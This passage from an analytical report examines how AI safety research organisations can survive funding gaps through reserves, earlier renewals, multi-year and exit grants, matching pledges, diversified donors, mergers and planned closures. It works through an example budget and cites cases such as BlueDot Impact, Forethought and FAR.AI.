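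The regrantors are insiders, though. The four who gave Timaeus its first $143,000 included Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. They found a promising group before the large funders did, perhaps because they knew the field well. But people with the same background might be slower to recognise a good idea from a field they had never worked in.

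New topics may now be easier to start than to expand. *We're building grantmaking.ai* launched with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 because its founders thought the field lacked the staff to handle small opportunities. Grants of that size can pay someone to test an idea for a few months. If the idea worked and the researcher wanted to hire a team, they would usually have to turn to a funder with firmer views and fewer open applications. Manifund's regrants average about $15,400, and the example organisation would need 78 grants of that size every year.

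## Reserves, longer grants and other remedies

The example organisation can't realistically win 78 small grants a year, so when a large grant ends, the organisation's $300,000 reserve has to cover the shortfall until another large grant arrives. If only funder A's renewal is late, the reserve lasts six months. If the contract ends as well, the shortfall is $75,000 a month and the reserve lasts four months, or three if funder B also stops its funding.

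These figures assume the director cuts no spending. The table shows what happens if the director saves $25,000 a month, roughly the cost of two researchers.

| What stops | No cut | Cut at once | Cut after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A | 6 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Funder A and the contract | 4 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| All three payers | 3 months | 4 months | 3 months |

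When only A is late, the director has time to wait for news. A cut after three months still lets the organisation last nine months in total, longer than the six to eight that a full SFF round takes. When the contract has gone too, three months of waiting uses up three-quarters of the reserve, and the same cut then adds only two weeks. The obvious people to let go in that case are the two researchers who worked on the contract. Dismissing someone on funder B's project would save only restricted money.

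Cutting early can also be a mistake. If A renews in month four, the organisation has lost two researchers unnecessarily and may need months to replace them. Notice periods also delay the saving, so two months' notice reduces the twelve months in the table to ten.

### Renewing on time

Some late renewals can be avoided at almost no cost. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that a renewal requires another investigation near the end of the old grant, which can be quicker than the first. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Conditional approval often takes another week or two, and in 2024 the median American nonprofit then waited 22 days for its money.

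Suppose funder A works at this pace, starts two months before the grant ends and needs the full three months to investigate. Its money arrives about two months late, and the reserve falls by $100,000.

The new grant may not refill the reserve. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grant normally takes effect when the last party signs, and grantees can't count earlier spending against it. Three renewals that each came two months late could therefore empty the reserve even if funders approved all of them. Grantees can request a start date while Coefficient is processing the grant, so it is worth asking for the day after the old one ends.

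A director can also make plans before the money arrives. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient conditionally approved have been paid, so it would be reasonable to cancel a planned redundancy once a grant has conditional approval.

### The same test with larger remedies

The next table shows the same test for three larger remedies, again with no cuts. The twelve-month reserve is $1.2 million. The three-year grant is general support from A at its present $600,000 a year, and the figures apply while the grant lasts. The final grant is six months of A's usual payments, which A makes as it leaves.

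| Remedy | A stops | A and the contract stop | All three stop | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | | |
| Twelve-month reserve | 24 months | 16 months | 12 months | $900,000 to build | Donors, customers or current research |
| Three-year grant | A keeps paying | 12 months | 6 months | About $336,000 that A might have withheld | Funder A |
| Final grant | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months | $300,000, only if A leaves | Funder A |

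### How large a reserve?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, aims for twelve months of reserves, which makes growth expensive. An employee who costs $150,000 a year also raises the reserve target by $150,000, so the first year of a new job requires $300,000. The centre planned to hire three to five people in 2026 and asked donors for $400,000, partly to expand and partly to maintain its reserve.

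The example organisation would need an extra $900,000 to reach the same target. This would take 15 years if it saved 5% of its income each year, or about four if it could charge its contract customer $2,000 a day. Restricted grants wouldn't help. Coefficient, for example, requires grantees to return unspent restricted money or ask for an extension, but doesn't require this for general support. A larger reserve would leave more money at risk if the fiscal sponsor failed.

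A more affordable target is the likely monthly shortfall multiplied by the longest likely wait in months. Losing A and the contract for eight months would cost $600,000, which is six months of spending. To reach this target, the organisation would have to find another $300,000, a third of what the twelve-month target requires.

It is hard to show that reserves help charities survive. Low net assets are among Tuckman and Chang's warning signs, and their model has had some success predicting financial trouble. But well-run charities are probably better at both saving and surviving, so comparing charities with and without reserves would exaggerate the benefit. The Center for AI Policy had about five weeks of spending in the bank when it made its last appeal. A bigger reserve would have given it longer to look for donors, but wouldn't have changed what funders thought of its work.

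The main objection to reserves is that money kept in the bank isn't funding research. This matters most to donors who expect very powerful AI soon. Consider a donor who thinks money will be useless after three years, and suppose that losing the team would mean losing a year of research, worth $900,000. Adding $300,000 to the reserve and never spending it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of losing the team by at least 33 percentage points. If the three payers each have an independent 80% chance of renewing every year, the organisation has about a 55% chance of losing half its income at least once in the three years. The extra reserve would have to save the team in about six out of ten such cases, which is plausible. An extra $900,000 could break even only if the team would otherwise certainly disband.

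Funders could leave less money idle by holding one emergency fund for several organisations. Ten groups like the example organisation would need $3 million to add $300,000 each to their own reserves. A shared fund of $1.5 million could give that amount to five of them in the same year. If the groups' losses were independent, the chance of more than five losing half their income in the same year would be only about 1%.

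But a fall in AI share prices would hit all ten at once and could exhaust the fund. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One of them said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had put the chance at 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. The 10% figure is an informal guess, but a chance that high is enough reason for each group to keep some money of its own.

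### Three-year grants

A long grant protects an organisation better if the funder pays it early. Suppose funder B and the customer have each promised one year of income. With a one-year grant from A, the organisation has 15 months of runway. With a three-year grant paid in yearly instalments, it can pay its full costs for 21 months, then has to wait for the third instalment. If A pays all $1.8 million at the start, the organisation has 27 months of runway.

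BlueDot Impact has had two multi-year grants for general support. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5 million over two years in 2024, and in 2025 it recommended a Good Ventures grant of $25,649,888 over three years. The second grant came before the first was due to run out, and raised BlueDot's yearly support from about $2.5 million to $8.5 million. An organisation can still use up a three-year grant early by growing. BlueDot grew from six to 20 people in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within a year, according to Manifund, though it has also raised much more money.

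Some funders have made grants longer than three years. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* reproduces the description of a five-year, £2.4 million grant to a research centre at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy planned to pay in yearly instalments. Outside AI safety, the Ford Foundation (2026) requires multi-year general operating grants to make up at least 50% of its worldwide portfolio. A portfolio-wide rule helps grantees that would be too nervous to ask for such grants.

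Longer grants take more time to obtain. Coefficient usually needs four to six months to investigate a complex or multi-year commitment, and approval and payment take about another month, for a total of roughly five to seven months. If the example organisation applied only when A's old grant ended, its six months of reserve could run out before the new grant was paid. A longer grant would still save staff time overall, since three yearly investigations would take about 60 hours.

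Critics can reasonably object that long grants protect weak work. If A has a 20% chance of refusing each yearly renewal, it has a 20% chance of saving $600,000 in the second year and a 36% chance of saving it in the third. By promising all three years at once, A gives up expected savings of $336,000. But if half of A's refusals would have come from staff shortages or changes in its own priorities, the expected cost of supporting weak work is only about $168,000. For a funder that can reliably judge quality after one year, that may still be too much, and a final grant would be cheaper.

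### Final grants from departing funders

A funder pays a final grant only if it leaves. If funder A has a 20% chance of leaving each year, promising a $300,000 final grant costs it an average of $60,000 a year, and none of that money sits in a bank in the meantime. The promise is useless if A collapses, as FTX did.

The clearest examples come from global health. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, decided in May 2019 to stop supporting Charity Science Health. Longterm Wiki's *Charity Science Health — Exit Grant* records a grant of $214,425 that December to cover the charity's running costs through May 2020 while it looked for other money. The charity therefore had a year after the decision before its support ended.

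A final grant can also help a team close one programme and start another. Good Ventures gave $368,587 to New Incentives, a charity that pays small sums to encourage people to use health services. According to Longterm Wiki's *New Incentives — Exit Grant and Immunizations Pilot*, $205,024 was for closing a programme for women giving birth in clinics and $163,563 was for testing payments for childhood vaccination. GiveWell later named New Incentives one of its top charities. If the funding had stopped suddenly, the team might have broken up before it could try the better idea.

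Bridgespan (2016) also suggests that a departing funder offer loans, help with planning and introductions to other donors. A loan suits a late renewal better than a lost one, because an organisation that never replaces the lost grant can't repay the loan. Introductions cost very little and may be worth more than the final cheque, because most large funders in the field choose whom to approach. Bridgespan warns that a funder that supports old grantees while it finds new ones is in effect running two grantmaking operations. This would be difficult for AI safety funders, which already have too few staff to run one.

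MacArthur Foundation staff who are ending a programme have a set of questions to work through. They plan the last grants by year, identify the grantees the foundation has supported for ten years or more, and consider the risks to each organisation. The NoVo Foundation handled its withdrawal in 2020 much worse. After giving $700 million, it suddenly put every grant under review, halved its staff and wound down major support for women and girls. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* criticises it for giving grantees sparse and confusing explanations.

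Coefficient doesn't promise a final grant in its FAQs. A director can ask for one, ideally while the relationship is good, but can't count it as runway until the funder agrees in writing.

### Spending caps and matching pledges

A funder can also limit how much of an organisation's budget it will pay. Open Philanthropy used to be nervous about paying more than half, but often did. It sometimes worked out what it considered its fair share, often about two-thirds. Coefficient's FAQs set no maximum.

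Grantees can limit how much of their budget they seek from one funder. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) describes one such limit. In 2013 GiveWell decided to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its operating budget. Less than two years later, it kept that limit for its work on top charities but raised it to 50% for the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown to about half of GiveWell's expenses.

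A strict cap on a funder's share of the budget can deepen the loss when other income falls. Funder A pays exactly half of the example organisation's budget. If A had a 50% cap and the contract shrank by $100,000, A would have to cut its grant by $100,000 too, and the organisation would lose $200,000 instead of $100,000.

Matching pledges have the same weakness, because the funder gives less when other donors give less, but they give those donors a reason to donate. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, applicants choose the matching rate, a deadline and how much they want as an ordinary grant before matching begins. Applicants who ask for less SFF money per outside dollar get a bigger boost in the S-process.

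Suppose the example organisation asks for the first $100,000 as an ordinary grant and up to $200,000 in matching funds, at one dollar for each dollar it raises. SFF recommends $300,000 on 30 September. By the end of December the organisation has raised $80,000, so it can claim $80,000 in matching funds, for a total of $180,000 from SFF. It can submit the claim only after the quarter ends, and SFF then has to check the donations. If funder A is late during the same three months, the organisation will have spent $150,000 of its reserve before it can make the claim.

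Several other rules matter to an organisation that is short of cash:

- Each quarterly claim must be for at least $10,000.
- The pledge isn't legally binding.
- Donations count only if they arrive after SFF announces the pledge. An organisation that needs money in August therefore has a reason to ask a donor to wait until October.
- Money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own funders doesn't count. Since Moskovitz joined Tallinn in 2026, this rule would seem to exclude grants from Coefficient, the field's largest funder.

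An organisation that badly needs the money should probably ask for a large ordinary grant and a high matching rate. At a rate of four dollars for each dollar raised, it could claim the full $200,000 by raising $50,000.

A funder can also use matching to reduce its support. Open Philanthropy covered all of EA Funds' operating costs and a substantial part of the Long-Term Future Fund's budget before it began matching other people's donations in 2023. The match may have encouraged some donors, but it didn't attract enough of them, and two years later the Long-Term Future Fund was turning down applicants for lack of money.

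### Public appeals and a wider set of donors

An appeal works best when it is made long before the money runs out. Forethought, which researches how society should handle superintelligent AI, set a good example with its *2025 Fundraiser*. It announced roughly a year ahead that its money would run out in mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to continue at its baseline budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well.

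Forethought's two budgets for 2026 were $4.1 million for about 13 staff and $5.1 million for about 16. With even spending, the money that would last until mid-December on the smaller budget would run out by early October on the larger one. Publishing both budgets lets donors and prospective employees see how much the new jobs would shorten the runway.

AI Safety Camp, a remote programme in which newcomers work on research projects, divided its funding appeal into tiers. The first $126,000 would cover the basic costs of its next edition. Another $54,000 would let it plan further ahead and look for an additional organiser. SFF was matching donations until 31 March 2026, with up to $50,000 still available. Tiers show donors what their money will buy, but the camp would still have to hire an organiser on one year's donations.

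FAR.AI relied on larger funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025 as Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI argues that this variety will help it offer long-term jobs and cope with changes in funding, but the announcement does not break down the total by funder. SFF recommended $919,000, about 3% of the total, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge. If one funder gave 80% and the other four gave 5% each, FAR.AI's funding would be about as diversified as if it had 1.5 equal funders.

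Fundraising from many donors also takes researchers away from research. A $600,000 grant that requires 20 hours of the grantee's time brings in $30,000 an hour. If 100 people give $500 each, and each gift takes 15 minutes of thank-you notes, receipts and matching paperwork, the group spends 25 hours raising $50,000. That is $2,000 an hour, not counting the time spent writing the appeal. An eight-person group with no fundraiser should probably look for a few more medium-sized donors before seeking hundreds of small ones.

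Funders can pay for some of this time. Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some teams offered money to applicants who had spent a lot of time on an investigation that ended in rejection. Payment was at Open Philanthropy's discretion, and the usual maximum was $2,500 for the first ten hours and $250 for each further hour, so an applicant who spent 20 hours could receive $5,000. Such a payment would barely extend the example organisation's runway, but it gives the funder a reason not to waste applicants' time.

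### Merging or closing

Two small groups that merge can share a director, a lease and a bookkeeper, but whether their income also becomes safer depends on who pays them. If the example organisation merged with a group of the same size and a similar mix of payers, but none in common, its concentration score would halve from 0.375 to 0.19. If the two shared only funder A, and it provided half of each group's income, the score would fall only to 0.31. Funder A might also give the merged group less than it had given the two separately. Merging is easier for projects at the same Model A sponsor, since they are already part of one legal entity and don't have to create another.

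The field's best-known recent merger, of Timaeus into Resolution, looks more like a way to grow than a rescue. In 2025 SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, three-quarters of it as a matching pledge. Resolution's grant was far larger. A group that waits until it has two months of cash left will have much less to offer a merger partner, and the partner will have to take on its payroll almost immediately.

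The Long-Term Future Fund is one example of a planned closure, although it was a funder and had no research team to disband. It had about $3.7 million left to pass on, and Lightcone Commons agreed to waive its fees on the part that went through its first round.

A research group that closes needs money for notice periods, final reports and the transfer of its code and data. The example organisation would also need funder B's agreement to move B's project and unspent grant to another organisation. If it had lost both funder A and the contract, giving all staff two months' notice would cost $150,000 more than B's payments cover. The reserve would last four months, so the director would have to begin an orderly closure after two.
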